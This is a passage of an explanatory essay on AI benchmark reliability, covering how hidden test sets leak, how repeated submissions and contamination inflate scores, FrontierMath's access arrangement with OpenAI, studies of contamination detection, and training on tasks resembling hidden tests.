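Another route is privileged access, since staff, question writers and sponsors may see items that the public can't. ARC Prize named five AI companies as sponsors of its third benchmark when it announced a verification programme. Its policy gives sponsors no access to the hidden sets or influence over the tests. Board members and staff must disclose any interest in a company whose models they test and stay out of decisions about it. A panel of academics reviews the policy, but not every result.

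None of these precautions stops developers from studying the public examples and training a model on thousands of similar tasks.

### What a score gives away

Suppose 100 teams each submit a program that would solve exactly half of all tasks of a certain kind in the long run. The hidden test has 120 such tasks. On average a program gets 60 right, with a standard deviation of √(120 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 5.5 tasks, or 4.6 percentage points. The best of 100 independent results lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the winner can expect

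50% + 2.5 × 4.6% ≈ 61%.

On a fresh set of tasks the winner would score about 50%, because the organisers have picked the luckiest of 100 equally good programs. This happened even though nobody cheated and no question leaked.

The size of this effect depends on the number of submissions and, much more, on the number of tasks:

| Submissions, each with a true accuracy of 50% | Expected best score on 120 tasks | Expected best score on 10,000 tasks |
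|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 57% | 50.8% |
| 100 | 61% | 51.3% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 51.6% |

Real entries often share code and make the same mistakes, so 100 of them behave like a smaller number of independent ones. But a single team that makes many submissions can use the scores to improve its answers, as well as having more chances to get lucky. Suppose a team submits 100 sheets of random answers to a test of 120 yes-or-no questions, then reverses all the answers on any sheet that scores below half. The sheets are now right about 54% of the time on average. If the team then answers each question by majority vote among the sheets, it gets about 77% right without reading any of the questions.

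That trick wouldn't work on ARC, where a random grid is almost never correct. But a team can still try many versions of a working program and keep whichever scores best, which turns the hidden test into a validation set. Organisers can limit this by accepting fewer submissions or reporting scores less often. ARC Prize tells companies that its evaluations are not a development tool and not to expect repeated rounds of feedback. Competitions used the same 100 private tasks for years, which is more worrying.

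### Image benchmarks survived heavy reuse

By the late 2010s, computer vision researchers had been tuning their models against the same few test sets for years. If the scores had revealed as much about those test sets as is mathematically possible, much of the apparent progress could have been overfitting.

*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested this. The researchers collected new images by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing models on them. Every model did worse on the new images, but their ranking hardly changed, and each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one.

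The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that if models had overfitted to the test set, newer ones should have lost the most accuracy when the images changed, because they had had more time to absorb information about the old test. On CIFAR-10 the newer models lost the least, and the 2018 study concluded that tuning on the test score had not led to overfitting there. It attributed the general drop to the models' difficulty with natural variation in images.

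Competitions on the website Kaggle provide similar evidence. Entrants see their scores on one set of examples while they work, and a second set decides the final ranking. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared the two sets of scores in more than 100 competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting.

These results are reassuring about rankings but less so about absolute scores, because every image model scored lower on fresh images than its published accuracy. There are several reasons to doubt that the results carry over to language models, and the CIFAR-10 study left language modelling as an open question.

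One reason is that CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so luck adds little to a score even after 1,000 submissions (last column of the table above). A test with 120 tasks offers much less protection against luck.

Information about a test can also reach language models in more ways than it reached the image classifiers. The CIFAR-10 test images and labels were always public, but researchers trained on a fixed training set that excluded them, so their models could learn about the test only through choices people made after seeing scores. A language-model developer who trains on web text can include test items by accident, and can also generate practice tasks in a popular benchmark's format. The image studies found that one fairly narrow channel did little harm, so they are weak evidence about these wider ones.

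### The gap between public and hidden scores

A tester who suspects that a model has memorised the public tasks can compare its scores on the public and hidden sets. If the two sets are equally hard and the public score is much higher, familiarity with the public tasks is a likely cause.

Before ARC Prize accepts a new score from an outside submission, it checks that the public and semi-private scores are close. It allows a difference of 10 percentage points for ARC-AGI-1, whose public tasks are easier than its hidden ones; 3 points for ARC-AGI-2, whose public and hidden tasks are closely matched in difficulty; and 15 points for ARC-AGI-3, whose public tasks are harder. It also tracks the gap over time and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked or that developers have overfitted to them.

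Small tests make both uses difficult. Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 50% on two sets of 120 tasks each. The difference between its two scores has a standard deviation of

√(0.25/120 + 0.25/120) ≈ 6.5 points,

so chance alone will produce differences of up to about 13 points in 95% of cases. If memorisation raised the public score by ten points, this comparison would usually miss it.

By the same arithmetic, the 3-point limit for ARC-AGI-2 looks very strict. A system equally good at both sets, with a true accuracy near 50%, would fall outside it about two times in three. That figure is somewhat too high, because the calculation treats each task as a coin toss, and matching the sets for difficulty removes some of the chance variation. Scores near zero or 100% also vary less. But ARC Prize scores a single run rather than an average of several, so much of the chance variation remains,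 and a system that passes the check may have passed by luck.

A narrowing gap is also hard to interpret, even when the numbers are precise. If last year's best model scored 80% on the public tasks and 60% on the hidden ones, and this year's scores 95% and 92%, the hidden tasks may have leaked. Or the new model may have learned the general skill, so it should do about equally well on tasks it has and hasn't seen. The gap also has to shrink as both scores approach 100%, whatever the cause. On ARC-AGI-3 the hidden tasks are the easier ones, so a leak would tend to widen the expected gap.

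Equal scores on the public and hidden sets don't prove that a model generalises, either. If developers have trained on tasks that resemble both sets, both scores rise. Comparing the scores works best for detecting gross memorisation of public items, and it reveals little about what else a model has practised.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested six hypotheses about why benchmarks become less informative over time. One was that hidden benchmarks stay informative for longer, as one might expect if secrecy worked well.

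They drew most of their sample from 61 reports by major developers, which mentioned 190 benchmarks. From these they kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had clear scoring and up-to-date results, then added others to fill gaps, for a total of 60. They call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart and are near the highest level that seems attainable. To measure this they compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅, on a test with n items:

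S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

SE = √[ (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n ]

SE is the estimated uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. An S near 1 means the difference is small compared with this uncertainty, so the benchmark no longer separates the leading models.

On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the five best models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%. SE is 3.4 points, R is 0.30 and S is 0.92, a value the study classes as very high saturation. Nearly half of the 60 benchmarks were saturated on this measure, and older benchmarks were saturated more often than newer ones.

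Benchmarks with private test data were not systematically less saturated than public ones. The two groups were of similar age, so age doesn't explain the result. Secrecy also showed no reliable effect in a statistical model that accounted for several properties at once.

However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. A sample that small could easily miss even a large benefit of secrecy, so the study gives little reason to think there is none. The measure also depends on a debatable choice to divide by √n in the formula for SE, instead of the usual n. Akhtar and colleagues do this to stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, but it makes all the estimates less certain. Dividing by n would lower S for Math-500 from 0.92 to 0.14, which counts as low. They report that the two formulas rank the benchmarks in a similar order (a correlation of 0.92), but that only 18.3% of benchmarks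 fall in the same one of five categories under both.

Even if the finding is right, it has several possible explanations. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores converge once developers know what a test's items are like, even if no item has leaked. That is plausible, but some private items may have leaked through queries, or the leading models may share a weakness that holds them all at the same level. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, has an S of 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when models bunch together below the attainable maximum, but S is calculated with the highest observed score as the maximum, so a high S can mean either stagnation or saturation.

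A benchmark with a hidden test set may also saturate because models have mastered the task. A perfectly hidden test of two-digit addition would saturate as soon as several models could add, and its scores would be accurate. Hiding a test set is meant to keep scores accurate, whereas the study measured how close together the scores were. Akhtar and colleagues note that saturation can be good news when a benchmark measures a well-defined ability.

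### FrontierMath and the cost of secrecy

Readers can't look at the questions in a hidden test set, dispute the answers or repeat the test, as they can with a public benchmark, so they have to trust whoever holds it. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is an unusually well-documented example of what can go wrong, largely because Epoch has published the details itself.

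Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems, which range from undergraduate level in Tier 1 to research level in Tier 4. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. Epoch has published only 12 of the problems, but one AI company has seen most of the rest.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned the first 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions, except for a planned holdout of 50 problems for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, which it received only shortly before OpenAI announced its model o3. Many of the mathematicians who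 contributed problems didn't know about the arrangement, and Epoch has since said that it should have told them more clearly.

In the discussion under the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to use the problems for training. One reader advised Epoch to get that in writing. These Epoch pages contain no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check.

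Epoch AI's main safeguard for FrontierMath is withholding some problems and solutions from OpenAI. By the time Epoch published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 problems, with solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20. If OpenAI's models had trained on the solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the rest. Epoch has published this comparison for two models, first in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

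| Model | Problems | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on Epoch's holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% (5 of 28) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

Epoch correctly concluded that the GPT-5.2 Pro result showed no evidence of overfitting. On Tier 4, the model even scored higher on the holdout than on the other problems. So did GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on a set of unusually intensive test runs, notes that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were in the holdout.

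But the 20 held-out problems may be easier, so the comparison could hide a moderate amount of overfitting. The table would look the same if training on the solutions had raised GPT-5.2 Pro's score on the other 28 problems from 8% to 18%. Testing another company's models on both groups of problems would give an idea of how the groups compare in difficulty. In Tiers 1–3 the difference is in the direction that overfitting would cause, but with only 53 held-out problems, chance can easily produce a gap of ten points.

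The holdout is also less secret than the word suggests. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the held-out questions and lacks only Epoch's solutions. In Tier 4, it originally had neither. But after Epoch's own software ran into timeouts, Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by typing the problems into the ChatGPT website, so all 48 questions, including the 20 held-out ones, passed through OpenAI's servers. Those 20 are therefore semi-private for OpenAI, in the sense used above.

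Secrecy also made errors in the test harder to find. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the revised version of June 2026 corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the collection. The revision came about 19 months after the benchmark was announced, and Epoch had been publishing scores in the meantime. A model that answers a question correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so those scores were off by an unknown amount, and perhaps by more for the strongest models. Public benchmarks contain errors too, but anyone who finds one can report it, whereas almost nobody outside Epoch and OpenAI could look for errors in FrontierMath.

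As a compromise, Truong and colleagues propose that the keeper hide the questions and answers but publish the design, meaning what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. They point to the SAT, whose publisher releases detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. Publishing the design would help outsiders judge whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests, but it would also give developers a better idea of what to train for. It wouldn't have exposed the faulty answers in FrontierMath, because finding those requires reading the problems. An independent reviewer who signs a confidentiality agreement can check the items, but is one more person who might leak them and whom everyone else has to trust.

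## Test items in the training data

Most of the well-known benchmarks for language models are public, so training data that covers a large part of the web will probably include some of their items. How much this contamination raises a score depends on the form the items take in the data, how often they appear, and what training follows.

### Forms of contamination

Here is an invented test item: "A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 30. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 18. The table lists six forms in which this item could enter a training set, starting with the closest to the original.

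| Form | What the training data contains | Would a search for the item's wording find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The question alone | Yes |
| Copy with answer | The question, then "48 − 30 = 18" | Yes |
| Paraphrase | "Four dozen rolls come out of the oven and the shop sells 30. What remains?" | Probably not |
| Translation | The question in Portuguese | No |
| Discussion | A forum post: "The bakery one is 18, I forgot to subtract" | Only if the post quotes the question |
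| Data from a contaminated model | Exercises by another model that trained on the item, some with the same bakery and numbers | Only if that model repeats the wording |

Discussions of test items turn up in blog posts, teaching materials and published solutions, as Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, point out. The last form is the hardest to trace. Developers often train one model on the output of another, and Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, include such output among the leaks that survive the removal of exact duplicates. A developer can filter its own data carefully and still inherit test items from somebody else's model. (A problem about a florist, with other numbers, would be lookalike training and not contamination.)

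A forum post that gives away the answer to a test question can be very useful to a model even if its wording is far from the original, while an exact copy of the question may not include the answer. An experiment by Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, suggests that this difference matters. They trained a model on half the questions from six benchmarks, together with worked solutions, and it scored an average of 8.8 points higher than a model trained only on other material. They also used the questions in a short period of reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model's own correct answers but supplied no solutions. This didn't improve scores significantly more than using other questions.

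Looking up an answer during the test is a separate problem. A model with web access might find the baker question and its solution online, even if neither was in its training data. The tester can prevent this by disabling search in the harness. But a contaminated model keeps its advantage offline, because the information is in its weights.

### Models trained on known numbers of copies

To measure how contamination affects a score, researchers need two models that differ only in whether they trained on the test. Outsiders can't get such a pair from a company, so Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained their own from scratch. They used MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of the whole test set into ordinary web text, and trained one model for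 each combination of copy count and model size. The five model sizes ranged from 34 million to 344 million parameters.

The models then had to write out solutions, and a program checked the final answers. The clean models solved practically nothing. Models trained on up to ten copies did about as badly, but scores jumped to near the maximum at around 100 copies.

Schaeffer and colleagues then made two altered versions of the test. One reworded each problem but kept its numbers, and the other kept the wording but changed the numbers and therefore the answer. On both versions, even models trained on 316 copies of the test fell to the level of the uncontaminated models, at most 0.04%. They had memorised the solutions but learned no mathematics that carried over to a reworded problem.

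A hundred copies of the test come to about 140 million tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes), or about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest's. Commercial models train on far more text, so the threshold of 100 copies may not apply to them. They can also do some of the mathematics unaided, and a large model that has memorised one key step may be able to work out the rest. The experiment could not show how memorisation and ability combine, because its models had no mathematical ability.

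The exposure affected the models' probabilities much sooner than their answers. Cross-entropy loss measures how improbable a model finds a given text, in this case the official solutions. As developers use more computation C, the loss tends to follow a curve

L = E + K · C^(−α)

where E is a floor that no amount of computation would get below, and K and α are constants fitted to the data. For the clean models, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated a floor of 3.594. Almost all the models that had met even one copy were already below it, and at 316 copies the estimated floor was 0.0347. They infer that, on the usual assumptions, one copy of the test is worth more than an infinite amount of clean training. That requires extending a curve fitted to five small models all the way to infinity, so the figure is shaky. But a single copy did change the probabilities, at a dose where the test scores showed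 nothing.

### When the advantage fades

Schaeffer and colleagues trained some models for up to 16 times as long, always on fresh text, which diluted any contamination. The extra training lowered the loss on the test for clean models and raised it for heavily contaminated ones, which were forgetting what they had memorised.

Fine-tuning, a later round of training on a narrower set of examples, had a similar effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's own training problems, which are separate from the test, reduced test loss for models that had been trained on fewer than ten copies of the test and increased it for models trained on more. The increase is partly a sign that memorised answers are disappearing, but a developer might mistake it for damage done by the fine-tuning.

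Longer answers also helped, because a model reciting a solution can go wrong at every token. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for most models the loss on the t-th token of a solution is roughly

L(t) ≈ B + A · t^(−α)

so the chance of reproducing a whole solution of T tokens is about

P(T) ≈ exp[ −B(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α) ].

Here B is the uncertainty that remains however far the model has got, while the other term shrinks as it settles into the memorised text. There are three cases:

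- If B is clearly above zero, the chance falls exponentially with length. With B = 0.01 and A = 0, it is 37% for a solution of 100 tokens and under 2% for one of 400.
- If B is about zero and α is at most 1, the chance falls more slowly but still tends to zero.
- If B is about zero and α is above 1, the chance levels off at exp[−A/(α − 1)]. A model that gets through the opening can then recite a solution of any length.

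Temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, can move a model from the third case to the second. For the largest model, trained with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. These effects don't protect a multiple-choice test, where the model needs to recall only a letter or a few words.

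### LeakScale

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured contamination in larger models with short tasks of this kind. Each task asks for working code but leaves out one value, and offers four options for it. A Python task might call for a function that keeps the records above some threshold, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the options. A private list links an arbitrary key shown in the task to the correct value. Nobody can work out the answer from the task alone, so a model without access to the list can only guess and will be right 25% of the time. A program inserts the chosen value into the code and runs it on hidden data to check the result.

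There were 2,048 of these tasks, half in Python and half in the database language SQL. For each language, Singh split the tasks in half and fine-tuned two copies of each model, one on the answers to each half. Each answer appeared 64 times in the training data, 32 times in each of two formats. For every task, one copy of each model had therefore seen the answer and the other hadn't, and the effect of exposure is the average difference between their scores. This design rules out the explanation that the exposed tasks were easier.

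| Model and language | Accuracy without exposure | Accuracy with exposure | Gain in points | Gain on paraphrased tasks | Gain with data fields renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | 7.2 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | 10.7 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

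All the gains are statistically clear, but they are surprisingly small for answers the model saw 64 times. Their exact sizes mean little outside the experiment, because Singh chose the temperature and the strength of the fine-tuning separately for each row and trained only one model per half. Each model also saw the answers close together at the end of training, unlike test items scattered across the web.

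The gains in LeakScale survived paraphrasing, whereas rewording the problems in the MATH experiment eliminated them. These results are compatible. In LeakScale, the same key appears in every version of a task, so a model that has linked the key to the answer doesn't need the rest of the wording. The small models in the MATH experiment needed the exact opening of a problem to begin reciting the solution. Paraphrasing a test therefore removes the benefit of contamination only if it also removes whatever cues the answer. A famous name or an unusual set of numbers could also be such a cue.

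### GSM1k, a fresh copy of an old test

Researchers who can't control how a company trains its model can write new questions that closely imitate the old ones and compare the scores. GSM8K, released by OpenAI in 2021, contains about 8,500 word problems in primary-school arithmetic, like the one about the baker. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style, without help from any language model, and called the set GSM1k.

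The comparison works only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. Zhang and colleagues matched the two sets on the number of steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match in three ways. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. Other people solved slightly more new problems than old ones in 15 minutes (4.4 against 4.1 on average). Two models whose training data predated GSM8K scored about the same on both sets.

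Other models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8% in the paper's latest version (the 13% still quoted is out of date). The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size of model. The strongest models of the time, including those from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, showed little or none. Even models with large drops could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6% but still solved more than half of them.

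Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the drop was larger in models that gave GSM8K's wording a higher probability, as one would expect if they had memorised it. It was, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. The models with the lowest and the highest probabilities were two versions of the same Mistral model, and their drops were similar. The Llemma models, whose developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data, had hardly any drop. Zhang and colleagues concluded that contamination probably explained only part of the drop. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or picked whichever version of a model did best on GSM8K.

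The strongest models may have done well because their developers kept the test out of the training data, or because the models had learned arithmetic well enough that having seen the test made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. All these results come from models tested between April and July 2024. The best of them already scored above 95% on GSM8K, so the test can no longer separate leading models.

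### SWE-bench Verified: faulty tests and remembered fixes

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports two faults in a benchmark that most leading developers had been using. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change. It succeeds if the changed code passes tests that were hidden from the model.

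The first fault is in those tests. OpenAI picked out 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other flaws.

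The 59.4% of audited problems with flaws comes to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. Flaws are probably rarer among the 362 problems OpenAI didn't audit, because it chose the other 138 for being hard to pass. The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly applied the percentage to the whole benchmark, which would mean nearly 300 flawed problems.

The second fault is contamination. OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns about each problem. GPT-5 had the official fix and could try different approaches, and a separate model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models reproduced details of some problems or fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced the corrected line of code and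 its exact position in the file when given only a problem's identification number. Nobody would guess these details, so this is strong evidence that the models had seen those particular problems. OpenAI doesn't say how many of the 500 problems each model had seen.

The two faults make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the description doesn't mention, a capable programmer will usually fail it, but a model that has memorised the original fix can pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, it wrote that the web framework Django had added a parameter called `edit_only` around version 4.1. The tests required that parameter, but the description didn't mention it. The model had apparently learned of it from Django's public release notes, which a human expert might also have read, so this case is closer to a discussion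 of the item than to a copy.

The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. If the 82 flawed problems can't be solved without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%, so the faulty tests alone may explain much of the slowdown. OpenAI also says that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure during training. That is plausible, but the audit doesn't measure how many points the exposure added. The Decoder notes that OpenAI may have a strategic interest in the claim, since a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals look better than they are.

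### How testers look for contamination

| Method | What the tester needs | What the method assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data, or a stand-in such as a web search | Leaked text keeps much of the original wording |
| High probability for the original wording | The model's probabilities, and similar text that it hasn't seen | Training makes seen text more probable than equally predictable unseen text |
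| High probability for the original order | The model's probabilities for the whole list of questions | The order is arbitrary, and the model read the questions in that order |
| Completion from memory | Only the ability to question the model | A model that had not seen the item couldn't supply the missing part |

The most direct method for a developer who has the training data is to check it for text that overlaps with the test items. Outsiders have to search elsewhere, such as on the web. Reddy and Karmakar searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and found both matching wording and the correct answer for 13.8% of them. A developer could have collected those questions, but the search doesn't show whether any particular developer did.

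Probability tests need a fair comparison, because a model can assign high probability to sentences it wasn't trained on. The two Mistral versions at opposite ends of the GSM8K ranking show how much the measure can vary for reasons unrelated to exposure. Testing the order of the questions avoids this problem. If the order is arbitrary, a model that wasn't trained on the list should be no more likely to favour that order than any other. A tester can compare the probability the model assigns to the original order with those it assigns to 99 random orders. The original would rank first by chance only one time in a hundred. But this method can't detect questions that leaked one at a time or in a different order.

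OpenAI tested whether the three coding models could complete text from memory, and the results were convincing because the missing parts were long and peculiar. Filling short gaps is much weaker evidence. Reddy and Karmakar removed either one wrong answer option or one long word from each MMLU question, then asked six models to fill the gap. On average, the models restored enough to flag 72.5% of the questions. Reddy and Karmakar compare this with the success rate of random guessing, but a model that understands physics can often work out a missing "acceleration" from the rest of the sentence. They did not include newly written questions, which would have shown how often that happens. One of the models also scored only 29% on the complete four-option questions, barely better than guessing, which suggests a faulty run.

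### Later training can hide the traces

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, usually go through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested whether contamination would still be detectable after the reinforcement learning. They used ten detection methods on the models they had fine-tuned on half of each benchmark's questions, to see how well each method could tell that half from the other. A method's score was how often it rated a random question from the training half as more likely to have been in the training data than a random question from the other half, so 50% is no better than guessing.

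Before reinforcement learning, several simple probability-based methods for detecting contamination scored about 73% on a 7-billion-parameter model. The researchers then trained the model on clean problems with reinforcement learning. After 156 steps, far fewer than some published reasoning models go through, the methods performed close to chance. But the contaminated model kept much of its extra score. After a shorter run of the same kind, it still averaged 5 points more than an uncontaminated model with the same training.

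Wang and colleagues trace this to a step called clipping, which limits how far a single update can change the probability of an answer. The detectors depend on a gap:

G = (average loss on correct answers to unseen questions) − (average loss on correct answers to seen questions).

A contaminated model has a positive G because it is more confident on questions it was trained on than on unseen ones. Its correct answers to unseen questions include more improbable ones, and clipping during reinforcement learning tends to cancel their influence. Training then strengthens the more ordinary answers, so the model's confidence on unseen questions rises towards its confidence on the others, and G shrinks. The mathematical argument relies on simplifying assumptions, but an experiment supports it. Reinforcement learning lowered one detector's score by 14.2 points with clipping and by only 2.2 points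 without it. Further fine-tuning on clean data didn't hide the contamination.

Reinforcement learning removed much of the evidence of contamination but left more than half of the resulting benefit. In the MATH experiment, by contrast, extra training weakened the memorised answers themselves.

Detection was no easier when contamination happened at the end of training. Wang and colleagues took finished reasoning models and fine-tuned them on test questions with worked solutions. One 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet almost every detection method performed close to chance. The model had also become more confident on unseen questions, so there was little difference to detect. The paper counts the whole gain as inflation, but the model may also have got better at the unseen questions, in which case some of the gain could come from practice with that kind of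 problem.

These models were fairly small, and the researchers contaminated them on purpose. Even so, a negative result from a probability test is now weak evidence that a reasoning model hasn't seen an item. A long verbatim recitation is still good evidence that a model has seen it.

### Tests that a model can take but not learn from

If contamination is hard to prevent and detect, publishers could release tests in a form that is useless for training. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this. When a language model reads a question, it stores numbers for each token so that it doesn't have to reread the question while answering. The publisher would run each question through a widely used model, then release these stored numbers, one further internal state and the correct answer, but not the question's text.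 A tester would load the numbers into the model under test and let it continue from there. Ordinary training requires the text, so a developer that collected the file with other web data would gain little from it.

Al-Lawati and colleagues set three requirements. Recovering the question from the numbers should be impractical, the model should answer about as well from the numbers as from the text, and the numbers should be translatable into other models' internal formats. They argue from earlier work that all this is feasible, but report no experiment that takes a benchmark through the whole process.

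The first two requirements are hard to meet together. If the numbers make a model behave as though it had read the question, a tester could probably get the model to write out the question by adding an instruction to repeat it. Researchers have recovered text from such stored numbers by other means, though Al-Lawati and colleagues note that this works much less well on newer model designs. A developer might not need the text, because it could load the published numbers and train the model to produce the published answer after them.

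A model may also do badly because translation between models garbled the question. Testers couldn't read the questions to check, so faulty items would be as hard to find as they were in FrontierMath. The format also doesn't suit conversations or tasks in which the model acts and sees the results, because later inputs depend on what the model has done. Storage is a smaller problem. The numbers for 100,000 tokens take up 50 gigabytes for one older model, but compression could reduce that to about 350 megabytes.

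The proposal would be most useful for stopping developers from collecting test questions unintentionally when they gather web pages in bulk, which is common. It would do much less to stop a developer that wanted to train on the test.

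## Training on tasks that resemble the hidden test

In lookalike training, a developer can prepare for a hidden test without seeing any of its items, by making other tasks of the same kind and training on those. The tasks share the format, rules or concepts of the test items but aren't copies of them, so a search for contamination won't detect them. An agreement not to keep test items doesn't prevent this training either.

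A programmer who has seen just the falling-cells puzzle can easily write a generator that scatters coloured cells over a grid and makes them drop to the bottom, slide to the left or pile up against a wall. The generator also produces the answer to each puzzle, so making a million of them takes little effort. If the hidden test then includes a puzzle in which cells slide to the right, a model trained on these puzzles has almost nothing left to work out.

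Language models can write the tasks too. In *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes a simple loop:

1. A model writes new tasks in the style of the public ones.
2. A model tries to solve them.
3. A checking program throws out the wrong answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning behind the right answers, then starts again.

ARC Prize thinks the loop can scale to millions of tasks, enough to reduce or even remove the model's need to adapt during the test. The loop requires a reliable checker, which exists for ARC grids and for much of mathematics and programming.

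Such practice can cover a hidden test quickly. Suppose the test draws on 10,000 kinds of task, all equally common, and the developer's generator also picks among them at random. After N generated tasks, the expected share of kinds that the training has covered is

c = 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^N.

That is about 75% after 14,000 tasks and over 99% after 50,000. A real generator does worse, because it repeats obvious tasks and misses kinds of task that nobody thought of. But the developer needs only public examples from the same source as the hidden items, not a leak.

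### One score, several explanations

If the hidden items come from the same source as the public ones, the hidden score partly measures how much of that source the training covered. Let c be the share of hidden kinds that the training covered, f the model's success rate on those familiar kinds, and u its success rate on unfamiliar kinds. Then

hidden score = c · f + (1 − c) · u.

A model might solve 90% of familiar kinds of task and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If its training covered three quarters of the kinds in the hidden test, it scores 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%. A model that solves 70% of the test without training on any of those kinds gets the same score.

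| Hidden kinds covered in training | Success on familiar kinds | Success on unfamiliar kinds | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 10% | 70% |
| 50% | 95% | 45% | 70% |
| None | – | 70% | 70% |

Anyone choosing a model for work unlike the test needs to know u, which ranges from 10% to 70% in this table. The score alone can't determine u, because it gives one equation with three unknowns. A larger test makes the 70% more precise but doesn't split it into its parts, and a new set of hidden items from the same source gives 70% again. Comparing public and hidden scores doesn't help either, because training on lookalike tasks covers both sets about equally.

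### ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2 and the colour code

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues claimed that models were being trained on tasks that resemble the hidden tests of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Keeping a test secret stops a model from reciting answers, but recent reasoning models can also solve tasks slightly different from those they trained on, which Chollet's team counts as real progress. This ability also means that a developer no longer has to cover every hidden rule exactly. If the public and hidden tasks are alike and there are enough practice tasks, some practice task will be close to almost any hidden one.

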